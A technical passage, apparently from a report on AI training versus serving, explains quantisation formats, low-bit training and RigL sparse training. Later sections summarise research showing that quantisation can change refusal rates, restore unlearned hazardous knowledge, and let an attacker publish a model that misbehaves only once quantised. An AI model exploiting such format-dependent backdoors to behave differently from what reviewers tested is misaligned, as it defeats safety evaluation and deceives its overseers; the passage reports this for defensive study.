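The scale has to be big enough to represent the largest weight it covers. If it also covered a weight of 7.0, it would have to be about 1, and the four example weights would be rounded to 1, 0, 0 and 0. Most formats therefore divide the weights into blocks, each with its own scale, so an unusually large weight reduces precision only in its own block.

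Floating-point formats such as FP8 work like scientific notation, using some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. The values they can represent are closer together near zero, where most weights are. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia report, describes the two main 4-bit floating-point formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4.

| Format | Possible values before scaling | Typical scales | Bits per weight, including scales |
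|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | Floating-point numbers with 4 exponent bits and 3 digit bits | One per block of 128 × 128 weights in DeepSeek-V3 | About 8 |
| INT4 | Whole numbers from −8 to 7 | Often one per 64 or 128 weights | About 4.1 to 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives | One per 32 weights, always a power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | The same as MXFP4 | One 8-bit floating-point scale per 16 weights, and one 32-bit scale for the whole grid | 4.5 |

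The next table shows the example weights converted to each 4-bit format, assuming 0.70 is the largest weight in its block. MXFP4 needs a scale of at least 0.70 ÷ 6, or about 0.117, so it uses the next power of two, 0.125. NVFP4 can use a scale very close to 0.117.

| Original weight | INT4, scale 0.1 | MXFP4, scale 0.125 | NVFP4, scale 0.117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.703 |
| −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.375 | −0.352 |
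| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.059 |

Each column is a correct 4-bit copy of the same weights, but no two columns match. Knowing only that a company serves a model "at 4 bits" is therefore not enough to determine which weights its users get.

### Quantising after training

The simplest method is to finish training and then convert the weights, as the K2-Horizon and A.X K2 teams did. It needs no gradients or optimizer state, so anyone who has the weights can do it.

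Developers often quantise only part of a model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used public 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, each with one scale per 128 weights. Red Hat's copy of Kimi K2 has 4-bit weights only in the routed experts, which are selected separately for each token. Attention, the output layer and the experts that process every token stay at 16 bits. The routed experts contain most of the weights, so this still saves most of the memory that quantising the whole model would save.

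With this method, the people who convert a model may not have trained or tested it. For example, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, and Red Hat made the 4-bit copy.

### Quantisation-aware training

In quantisation-aware training, each forward pass rounds the optimizer's master copy of the weights to the serving format and computes the loss with the rounded values, so that the model can adapt to the rounding errors.

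Rounding makes it hard to compute a useful gradient. With a scale of 0.1, any master weight between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.10. A tiny change within that range doesn't affect the loss, so the true gradient is zero and the optimizer learns nothing. The usual solution is the straight-through estimate, which computes the gradient for the rounded weight and applies it to the master weight as if the rounding had not happened:

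gradient for the master weight ≈ gradient for the rounded weight

Suppose a master weight is 0.12, so the forward pass uses the rounded value, 0.10. If the gradient is −0.5 and the optimizer subtracts 0.01 times the gradient, the master weight rises by 0.005 to 0.125. The rounded weight is still 0.10. After seven such steps, the master weight is 0.155, which rounds to 0.20, so the forward pass now uses 0.20. Without a master copy, each step would move the weight from 0.10 to 0.105, which would round back to 0.10.

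OpenAI used 4-bit weights during the post-training of its two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the expert weights are in MXFP4 and make up more than 90% of each model. NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b* lists the remaining weights as 16-bit. In the larger model, 114.7 billion expert weights at 4.25 bits each take 60.9 GB and the other 2.1 billion weights take 4.2 GB, for a total of 65.1 GB. This is close to the 60.8 GiB (65.3 GB) that OpenAI reports, which fits on one 80 GB chip.

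Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that quantisation-aware training of the model's expert weights in INT4 during post-training roughly doubled generation speed. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* adds that the developers kept the weights in full precision during training but used low-precision arithmetic for the training steps. Artificial Analysis (2025) puts the released model at about 594 GB, compared with just over 1 TB for the earlier 8-bit Kimi K2.

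Moonshot has continued to release 4-bit models. *GSQ* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5 as natively stored in a 4-bit format, and *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, which describes a converted copy of the model, lists MXFP4 weights and quantisation-aware training for Kimi K3. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that leading open mixture-of-experts models are commonly trained to compensate for the rounding errors of 4-bit weights, with some exceptions.

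*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains the procedure in more detail. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion weights. During post-training, the software rounds the 32-bit master copy of the expert weights to MXFP4, then converts the rounded values to FP8 so that the existing FP8 training software can use them. The second conversion loses no information as long as the scales within a block don't vary too much, because FP8 has enough extra exponent bits to represent each 4-bit value multiplied by its scale. DeepSeek checked its weights and found that they met this condition.

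When DeepSeek-V4 generates rollouts, the engine uses the 4-bit weights directly. DeepSeek says this makes the model's behaviour during sampling fully consistent with online deployment. The match is closer than in the GLM-5.1 run described earlier, where a 16-bit trainer sent its weights to an 8-bit engine.

### Training in 8 or 4 bits

Quantisation-aware training can simulate the rounding while the chip computes in a more precise format. A developer can also do the training arithmetic itself in few bits, which makes training faster.

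DeepSeek used FP8 to train V3, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used it for the large multiplications in the network's ordinary layers, in both the forward and backward passes. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

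Multiplying two grids of numbers means adding up thousands of products for each entry in the result. DeepSeek found that the H800's FP8 circuits kept only about 14 bits of the running total, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with 4,096 products. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial totals to 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

Nvidia went down to 4 bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a model with 12 billion weights that the company trained on 10 trillion tokens. Four measures kept the training stable:

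- About 16% of the ordinary layers, mostly at the end of the network, stayed at 16 bits. When Nvidia put every one of these layers in 4 bits, training failed.
- The software rounded gradients at random instead of always to the nearest value. With a step of 0.1, a gradient of 0.12 becomes 0.1 four times out of five and 0.2 otherwise, so the average is still 0.12.
- Weights shared a scale in square blocks of 16 × 16. The backward pass reads the grid of weights by column instead of by row, and square blocks give the same rounded values in both directions.
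- Before computing the weight gradients, the software mixed the input values in groups of 16, which spread any very large value across its group.

The loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit run's for most of the training, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% at the end. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version. It averaged 56.67% on coding tests, compared with 59.52% for the 8-bit version, though Nvidia suspects the difference may be noise.

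*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) applies the method to a model with 550 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia says this is the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training it knows of. To measure the effect of the format, the team copied the model at three points in training, continued training each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and found an average loss gap below 0.4% between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions. This is a weaker test than a separate run in 16 bits from the start, because the copies had already trained in 4 bits on at least 5 trillion tokens. Training also became unstable at one stage, but switching to 16 bits did not fix it.

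Evidence on how to choose between 4-bit methods is still limited. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several on medium-sized models but leaves larger production runs and post-training for future work.

| Model | Low-precision parts | Parts in higher precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | FP8 for most multiplications in training | Embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), output layer, choice of experts and attention; 32-bit master weights and gradients; 16-bit optimizer state |
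| gpt-oss (2025) | MXFP4 for expert weights in post-training and the released model | 16 bits for all other weights |
| Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model (2025) | NVFP4 for most multiplications in pre-training | 16% of ordinary layers, embeddings, output layer and attention; 32-bit master weights, gradients and optimizer state |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | INT4 for expert weights in post-training and the released model | Master weights |
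| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | MXFP4 for expert weights and for part of the attention system that selects earlier text | 32-bit master weights |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | NVFP4 for most multiplications in pre-training | Last 16 layers, attention projections, embeddings and several smaller parts |

Developers don't always test or release a model in the format they trained it in. Nvidia trained its 12-billion-weight model in NVFP4 but ran the benchmarks in 16 bits. It released Nemotron 3 Ultra in both 16-bit and NVFP4, and made the NVFP4 version by quantising the model after post-training.

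### What remains particular to training

If a laboratory trains as DeepSeek did with V4, the expert weights in the forward pass can have identical values in the trainer, the rollout engine and the serving engine. The outputs can still differ slightly because of the order of additions and other software details.

Only training needs the backward pass, gradients, master weights and optimizer state, and using fewer bits in the multiplications does little to shrink them. Training with DeepSeek-V3's number formats takes about 13 bytes per weight: four for the master copy, four for the gradient, four for Adam's two averages together, and one for the 8-bit copy. Nvidia's 4-bit training method takes more than 16 bytes because it keeps the optimizer state in 32 bits. Serving a model in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, takes just over half a byte per weight.

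The number format also doesn't determine which machines are allowed to change the weights. A company can use the same 4-bit weights for training and serving and still make them read-only on its serving machines.

But low-precision training makes inference chips more useful for training. The earlier estimate that 1,024 TPU 8i chips could repeat Kimi K2's pre-training in 34 days assumed 16-bit arithmetic running at a quarter of the chips' 4-bit speed. If 85% of the operations ran at full 4-bit speed, it would take about 12 days. Nvidia demonstrated the method on its own hardware, so the gain on a TPU might be smaller.

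The American export rules don't adjust for this. They use a measure called total processing performance, which counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, even when it does nearly the same job in training. On the same assumption about the share of 4-bit work, a customer just below the threshold for rented computing power could repeat Kimi K2's pre-training in about six weeks instead of four months by using chips with 4-bit circuits.

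Quantisation-aware training also makes the serving files more valuable to a thief. If a closed laboratory used it, its serving machines would hold the finished 4-bit model, with no quality lost in a later conversion. The files would be smaller than an 8-bit version and so quicker to steal. Without the master weights and optimizer state, the thief could not resume the original run exactly, but could still adapt the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, a single server of H100s is enough to fine-tune that model. Full training at sixteen bytes per weight would need about 1.9 TB, three times the memory of such a server, so OpenAI presumably means a method that trains a small set of extra weights.

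### Refusals after quantisation

The same-model assumption is weakest when a laboratory tests a model at 16 bits and quantises it afterwards. Benchmark scores usually change little. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the 16-bit version of one Nvidia model with the released NVFP4 version. Both scored 52.20% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified. The NVFP4 version scored 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and 1.9 points higher on GDPval, a test of professional tasks.

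Refusals may not follow the same pattern. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared the original and 4-bit versions of three small models (3 to 4 billion weights each). In one experiment, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and measured how often the model continued with harmful content. In another, the models responded to 400 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safety training) with no opening tokens supplied.

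| Model | Change in harmful replies after a compliant start | Change in compliance with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points (not significant) | +3.8 points (not significant after correction) |

Another language model judged the replies in these figures. When Kaya labelled a sample of the compliant-start replies by hand, the estimated increase for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Llama's 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so its change was not clearly an improvement in safety.

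Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have these effects. Random errors and shuffled copies of the real rounding errors moved the models in either direction, with an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The effect therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding, which helps explain why different 4-bit formats gave different results. The MXFP4 version of Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change after a compliant start, even though, by Kaya's measure, it lost more general ability than the default 4-bit version. Converting Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to 4-bit with the program llama.cpp shifted neither model.

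Earlier audits also disagree about the direction of the effect. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantisation can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. Kaya cites one audit in which some 4-bit methods and cruder 2- or 3-bit conversions changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points.

These results show that a good benchmark score at 4 bits is poor evidence that a model's refusals have stayed the same. They don't show how much a frontier model would change, because Kaya's models are hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones, and developers who use quantisation-aware training could run their safety training with the rounding already in place.

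Kaya's 8-bit versions had almost the same overall rates as the originals, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts after a compliant start. Laboratories therefore need to compare rates over many prompts rather than rely on a few changed answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 1% to 2%, a laboratory would need about 2,300 prompts for each version.

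### Removed knowledge that returns

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a finished model by changing its weights, a process called unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that much of the removed knowledge came back when the researchers converted the model to 4 bits. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, the model retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

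This probably happens because these methods change each weight very little, to avoid damaging everything else the model knows. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.14, rounding with a scale of 0.1 turns both values into 0.10 and erases the change. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that the steps between 8-bit values are about 16 times smaller than between 4-bit values. With a step of 0.00625, the two weights become 0.119 and 0.138, so the difference survives. Rounding also erased small changes in ROSE, which is why it could send so few changed weights after each training step.

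The finding matters most for a laboratory that removes a model's knowledge of a subject such as biological weapons, confirms the removal at 16 bits, and then serves a 4-bit copy. An outsider who downloads an open model could also restore the knowledge through ordinary quantisation. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantisation one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it needs no special prompts or further training. Quantisation might also undo other small corrections made late in training, but the unlearning experiments did not test that.

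Newer unlearning methods reduce the problem. *KUDA* (2026) tested its method at 16, 8 and 4 bits, including on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The 4-bit models were about as poor at using that knowledge as the 16-bit models, but they lost some general ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that its method consistently reduces the return of forgotten knowledge at 4 bits. The method aims to keep the knowledge suppressed even when rounding moves the weights slightly.

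### Models altered to misbehave after quantisation

Many different 16-bit models round to the same 4-bit model. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that this lets an attacker publish a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantises it. A website hosting the model would miss the problem if it tested only the uploaded file. In one example, the quantised model inserted advertising for a particular brand into its answers.

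The attacker must control the weights before the conversion. With an open model, anyone who uploads an altered copy could do this. At a closed laboratory, it would take an insider or an intruder who could change the training data or the checkpoint. Reviewers of the 16-bit model might then approve a release whose 4-bit version behaved differently, and the attacker would not have to alter the weights after the release.

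The conversion can also make a model safer. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantisation step to restore safety behaviour that later fine-tuning had weakened. Its average score for harmful answers was 7.64%, about five percentage points lower than the best alternative tested. A conversion program that can restore refusals could also remove them, so a company should protect that program and its settings as carefully as the training software.

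### Testing the format that users receive

A laboratory can avoid much of this uncertainty by running its safety tests on the exact weights it will serve. These tests would catch a change in refusals, the return of removed knowledge, and many kinds of hidden behaviour, if they include prompts that trigger them. They would not catch faults in the serving software, such as those at Anthropic.

Two developers have said clearly that they report results in the released format. OpenAI writes on its gpt-oss-120b page that it ran all evaluations of the model with the same MXFP4 quantisation as the release. Moonshot AI reports all its benchmark results for Kimi K2 Thinking in INT4, but this doesn't establish that safety tests used the same format. DeepSeek used 4-bit weights for V4's rollouts, so the model generated its training samples in its deployment format, which is useful but doesn't replace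 a safety test. These are all open models, and the statements don't cover closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

A developer's test also applies only while the format stays the same. Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* explains that Moonshot chose INT4 to suit Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Baseten, which hosts models for others, converts the weights to NVFP4 to run faster on the newer Blackwell chips. In the earlier example, this conversion would turn the INT4 weight of −0.30 into about −0.35. The change may be harmless, but Baseten or its customers would have to test the NVFP4 version to confirm that, because Moonshot's INT4 results don't cover it. A laboratory that serves one model on several generations of chips may likewise need to test each format it uses.

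## Sparsity and RigL: training a network in the form in which it is served

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, while sparsity sets many weights to zero. A zero weight adds nothing to the output, so in principle a machine doesn't need to store it or multiply by it. A network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero, and its density is the remaining share, so a network with 80% sparsity has a density of 20%.

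Developers usually make a sparse network by pruning. They train a dense network, which has all its connections, and remove the connections with the smallest weights, either at the end of training or gradually during it. Evci and Castro (2020) describe two drawbacks in *Improving Sparse Training with RigL*. The developer must be able to train the dense network first, which limits how large the sparse one can be, and much of the computation goes into weights that end up as zeros.

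*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues; preprint 2019, final version 2020) introduced RigL, short for "the rigged lottery", which skips the dense stage and keeps the network sparse throughout training. The program keeps changing which connections exist as the network trains. Researchers call this approach dynamic sparse training. A laboratory that used it could train and serve a network in the same sparse form, which has led to the claim that sparsity erases the distinction between training and inference.

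### How RigL changes the connections

RigL first decides how many connections each layer gets. The simplest choice is the same sparsity for every layer except the first, which stays dense because it is small and the network suffers badly without it. Another choice, the Erdős–Rényi rule, makes a layer's density proportional to:

(inputs + outputs) ÷ (inputs × outputs)

Small layers therefore keep a larger share of their connections. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs is ten times as dense as one with 1,000 of each. For image networks, a variant called ERK also accounts for the size of the image filters. The program then picks the connections at random and starts training. Each layer keeps the same number of connections throughout training.

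Every T steps, usually 100, the program replaces some of the connections in each layer. The fraction it replaces follows a cosine curve:

f(t) = (α ÷ 2) × (1 + cos(π × t ÷ T_end))

Here t is the current step, α is the starting fraction, and T_end is the step at which replacements stop. With α = 0.3, the program replaces 30% of the connections at the start, 15% halfway to T_end, and none at T_end. In their main experiments, Evci and colleagues stopped at step 25,000 of 32,000, so the connections stayed fixed for the last 7,000 steps.

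For example, a layer with ten possible connections and 50% sparsity has five connections at any time. At step 9,800 the formula gives a fraction of about 0.2, so the program replaces one of the five.

| Connection | Weight before | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 2 | None | 0.02 | None |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.06 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.09 | None (dropped) |
| 5 | None | −0.30 | 0 (new) |
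| 6 | None | 0.11 | None |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 8 | None | 0.07 | None |
| 9 | −0.62 | −0.01 | −0.62 |
| 10 | None | −0.04 | None |

The program drops connection 4 because its weight is closest to zero, so removing it should do little harm. It then adds connection 5, which has the largest gradient, ignoring sign, of the missing connections. Connection 7 has a larger gradient but already exists.

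A missing connection can have a gradient because the calculation doesn't use the connection's own weight. The gradient is the value at the connection's input multiplied by the error signal at its output. If these are 0.6 and −0.5 for connection 5, the gradient is −0.30. A large gradient means a small weight there would reduce the loss quickly.

The new connection starts at zero, so adding it doesn't immediately change the network's output. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the simplest optimizer, the next training step would move its weight to about 0.03.

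### The cost of an update

Let fS be the cost of a forward pass through the sparse network and fD the cost of a forward pass through a dense network of the same shape. An ordinary training step costs 3fS, a third of it for the gradients of the weights. When RigL updates the connections, it needs weight gradients for the missing connections too, so that part costs fD instead of fS. The update replaces the optimizer's usual change to the weights at that step. Averaged over T ordinary steps and one update, the cost per step is:

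(3 × fS × T + 2 × fS + fD) ÷ (T + 1)

The appendix to *Rigging the Lottery* gives this formula. With fS at 0.2fD and T at 100, the result is 61.4fD ÷ 101, or about 0.61fD. A dense training step takes 3fD, so RigL needs about 20.3% as much computation. Without the dense gradients it would need exactly 20%.

An earlier method, Sparse Networks from Scratch, computes dense gradients at every step. At the same sparsity, it would use 1.4fD of compute per step, or about 47% of what dense training uses. RigL's dense gradients take up a larger share of its compute in very sparse networks. At 99% sparsity, they raise the total from 1% of dense training's compute to about 1.3%.

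The program can process the dense gradients one layer at a time and keep only the largest, so they don't have to fill the machine's memory.

### Results on image models

Evci and colleagues tested RigL mainly on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The table compares RigL with several baselines and gives training compute relative to one normal dense run. The sparse networks have the same sparsity in every layer except the first.

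| Method | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | Training cost | Accuracy at 90% sparsity | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections that never change | 70.6% | 0.23 | 65.8% | 0.10 |
| Small dense network with as many weights | 72.1% | 0.20 | 68.9% | 0.12 |
| SET, which adds connections at random | 72.9% | 0.23 | 69.6% | 0.10 |
| RigL | 74.6% | 0.23 | 72.0% | 0.10 |
| Pruning | 75.6% | 0.56 | 73.9% | 0.51 |
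| Pruning, 1.5 times as many steps | 76.5% | 0.84 | 75.2% | 0.76 |
| RigL, five times as many steps | 76.6% | 1.14 | 75.7% | 0.52 |

The full dense network scored 76.8%. RigL almost matched it at 80% sparsity, but only with five times as many steps, which took more computation than training the dense network. Serving the resulting network took 23% of the dense network's computation. A longer pruning run reached nearly the same accuracy with less training computation. At 90% sparsity, RigL beat the longer pruning run with about two-thirds of the training computation.

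These comparisons depend on how the researchers estimated compute. In the 2019 preprint, Evci and colleagues treated pruning as using as much compute as dense training. The final version assumes that a pruning run stops doing arithmetic for each weight as soon as it removes that weight, which nearly halves the estimate for pruning.

Changing the connections during training matters more than which connections the network ends up with. Evci and colleagues took the connections that RigL had found, reset the weights to their original values, and trained again with the connections fixed. Accuracy was only 70.8%, almost as low as with fixed connections chosen at random.

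Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021) reimplemented RigL from its description in *Rigging the Lottery* for an independent reproducibility report. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, was within 0.1 percentage points of the original at each of three sparsities. However, RigL had little advantage over SET. RigL scored 91.7% and SET 91.3% at 90% sparsity, and 92.6% and 92.7% at 80%, with both differences within the variation between runs. They lacked the computing power to test the larger advantage reported on ImageNet.

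### Why GPUs are slow with scattered zeros

The figures above are counts of operations, not running times. Sundar and Dwaraknath simulated sparsity with a mask, which sets the unwanted weights to zero but leaves them in place, so their GPUs still did all the dense arithmetic.

Skipping the zeros is difficult because GPUs do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small dense blocks of numbers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) explains that scattered non-zero weights usually prevent the use of tensor cores. The chip then has to gather values from different places in memory and multiply them in its slower general-purpose circuits.

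According to *The Sparsity Roofline* (2023), tensor cores on Nvidia's A100 are 16 times as fast as those general-purpose circuits. A network that could use only the slower circuits would have to skip at least 15 of every 16 multiplications, or about 94%, to finish its arithmetic as quickly as a dense network on tensor cores. The paper found that small image networks could run only about 1.5 times as fast without losing accuracy. At 87.5% sparsity they needed an eighth of the operations but could not run eight times as fast.

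Better software helps somewhat. For *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (2020), Gale, Zaharia and colleagues wrote custom programs for Nvidia's V100 that ran sparse models 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast and used up to 12.8 times less memory.

Saving memory could matter more than saving arithmetic when a model generates text for a few users, because reading the weights then takes most of the time. But memory must also store the positions of the non-zero weights, and a simple map of them uses one bit for every possible connection. At 80% sparsity, 16-bit weights and the map average 4.2 bits per possible connection, about a quarter of the dense network's 16. With 4-bit weights, the average is 1.8 bits instead of 4, and the map takes up more space than the weights. Sparsity therefore saves less once a company has quantised the model.

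### Patterns that hardware can use

Developers can make sparse networks run faster by restricting where the zeros go. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the 2:4 pattern that Nvidia introduced with its Ampere chips. At most two in every four neighbouring weights can be non-zero. The chip stores those two with their positions and skips the others, which makes large multiplications almost twice as fast. But it skips only two weights in every four, so a network with 90% sparsity gets no extra speed from its other zeros.

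This pattern also suits the forward pass better than the backward pass. The forward pass reads the grid of weights by row, while the backward pass reads it by column to compute the gradients of the layer's inputs. If every row in a four-by-four grid keeps only its first two weights, all the rows fit the pattern, but the first two columns don't because they have no zeros. A chip could therefore speed up serving with a given set of weights without speeding up all of training.

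Other researchers have designed patterns for dynamic sparse training itself:

- *Dynamic Sparse Training with Structured Sparsity* (2023) modifies RigL so that every neuron in a layer has the same number of incoming connections, which gives the data a regular shape. It matched RigL's accuracy once the program could also remove whole neurons.
- *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) keeps weights only along diagonals of the grid. On an image model, its software ran faster than standard sparse software with the same number of non-zero weights. It also predicted text better than other dynamic methods in tests on the two smaller versions of GPT-2, an old language model.
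- Block sparsity keeps or removes whole squares of weights, which tensor cores can multiply as usual.

Cerebras, by contrast, markets its wafer-sized chip, the WSE, as able to skip individual zeros wherever they are. Its software for the chip includes RigL, so developers don't have to implement it themselves. The RigL code saves a copy of the dense gradients before applying the mask, and stops with an error if that copy is missing when it needs to update the connections. The code shows that a chipmaker supports RigL, but not how much time the method saves or whether anyone has trained a large model with it.

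### Sparse language models

RigL was less successful with language from the start. In the original paper, it did worse than pruning on a small text-prediction network. Larger tests came later. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual optimizer causes a specific problem.

When they trained language models with RigL or SET, the loss jumped after every change of connections and then slowly recovered. The jumps were larger in larger models. Xiao and colleagues traced them to Adam, which divides its running average of the gradients by the square root of its running average of their squares. An established weight has a long history in both averages. A new connection starts with both at zero, so after its first gradient, g, with Adam's standard settings, they are:

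average of gradients = 0.1 × g

average of squared gradients = 0.001 × g²

The new weight moves by 0.1 divided by the square root of 0.001, or about 3.16, times the learning rate, however small its gradient is. Established weights typically move by less than the learning rate. Adam corrects for this at the beginning of training, but the correction depends on the step count of the whole run, so a connection that appears at step 10,000 gets almost none.

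Xiao and colleagues gave each new connection its own step count, so that the connection's first update is no larger than the learning rate. They gradually raised the learning rate for new connections over ten steps and used a higher overall rate for sparser networks. The table gives the results for a model with 350 million weights trained on 2.6 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

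| Sparsity | Connections that never change | RigL | RigL with the corrections | SET | SET with the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.90 | 25.75 | 22.52 | 24.71 | 21.61 |
| 70% | 23.55 | 27.83 | 24.01 | 26.38 | 22.93 |
| 80% | 25.40 | 28.85 | 24.78 | 27.87 | 23.93 |
| 90% | 27.44 | 29.90 | 26.50 | 28.96 | 25.85 |

Without the corrections, RigL did worse than keeping the connections fixed. Even with them, choosing new connections at random worked better than RigL's main idea, choosing those with the largest gradients. The comparison with fixed connections may be slightly unfair, because the fixed runs apparently didn't get the higher learning rate.

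In a larger test, with 1 billion weights and 13.1 billion training tokens, the corrected version of SET reached a perplexity of 15.61, close to the dense model's 15.56. With blocks of 64, a model of that size ran only about 1.3 times as fast at 70% sparsity and 1.6 times as fast at 95%.

A laboratory short of training text might have another reason to use sparsity. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained 500 models, again adding connections at random, and fitted a formula for how much a model gains from seeing the same text repeatedly:

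effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* measures how slowly repetition loses its value. R* was 4.4 for dense networks and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. By this formula, 16 passes over 1.3 billion tokens are worth about 6.8 billion fresh tokens to a dense network and 9.3 billion to the sparse one.

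Wu and colleagues estimate that, when trained on 1.3 billion different tokens, a network with about 60% sparsity could match the best dense network with an eighth of its training computation. This assumes that the hardware skips every zero. If it skipped none, the saving would be about threefold. The largest models they used to check their formula were equivalent to dense networks of 7.68 billion weights, so their projections for models with hundreds of billions of weights are much less certain.

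No frontier model is publicly known to use RigL. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues still described dynamic sparse training as underexplored for large language models, and both 2026 papers favour random growth over RigL's rule. Closed laboratories reveal little about how they train, so one could be using RigL privately, but its modest speedups on GPUs give them little reason to.

### Mixture-of-experts models

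People sometimes call mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 sparse too, but they work differently from a network trained with RigL.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones, but the machines still store all the experts. In a network trained with RigL, a missing connection is missing for every token, so the machines don't have to store a weight for it.

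| | Pruned network | Network trained with RigL | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored during training | All at first | Only existing connections | All |
| Weights stored for serving | Only remaining connections | Only existing connections | All |
| Weights used for one token | All that are stored | All that are stored | Those in the chosen experts and the shared layers |
| What changes the selection | Pruning, during or after training | Updates during training | The router, for every token |
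| Use of tensor cores | Poor, unless the zeros follow a suitable pattern | Poor, unless the zeros follow a suitable pattern | Good, because each expert is dense |

Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 3% of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token. A network of the same total size with 97% sparsity would do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token but store only about 31 billion weights, plus their positions. Kimi K2 needs far more memory, but tensor cores can process its experts at full speed, which helps explain why developers prefer the mixture-of-experts design.

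Training and serving also differ in models that use routing. Routing happens during both, but only the trainer computes gradients and updates the experts and the router.

### What sparsity leaves in place

Training a sparse network with RigL removes one difference between training and inference but leaves the others. The trainer and the server can store the same connections and run the same forward pass, whereas a pruned network has fewer connections when served than it had at the start of training. Pruning creates that difference, so a laboratory that trains a dense network and serves it without pruning also uses the same network for both.

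Training with RigL still needs a backward pass, optimizer state and stored activations. It also occasionally needs dense gradients, which include values for connections that the served network doesn't have. Growing connections at random avoids the dense gradients but still needs the rest.

Sparse training matters for the limited-hardware assumption mainly because it needs less memory. A network with a trillion possible connections and 80% sparsity has 200 billion weights. At the conventional sixteen bytes per weight, these take 3.2 TB during training, and a map of their positions adds about 0.1 TB. That fits on four of the 1.1 TB servers from the earlier example, with some room for activations, while a dense network of the same shape needs fifteen. Storing all the dense gradients at once, as Cerebras's code does, would add 2 TB at 16 bits.

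Sparsity also reduces the memory needed for serving. At 8 bits, the same sparse network takes about 0.3 TB, so training still needs roughly ten times as much memory as serving. Sparse networks usually perform worse than dense ones of the same full size, so this one probably wouldn't match a dense model with a trillion weights. But it may perform better than a dense network that fits in the same memory, as RigL did against the small dense networks.

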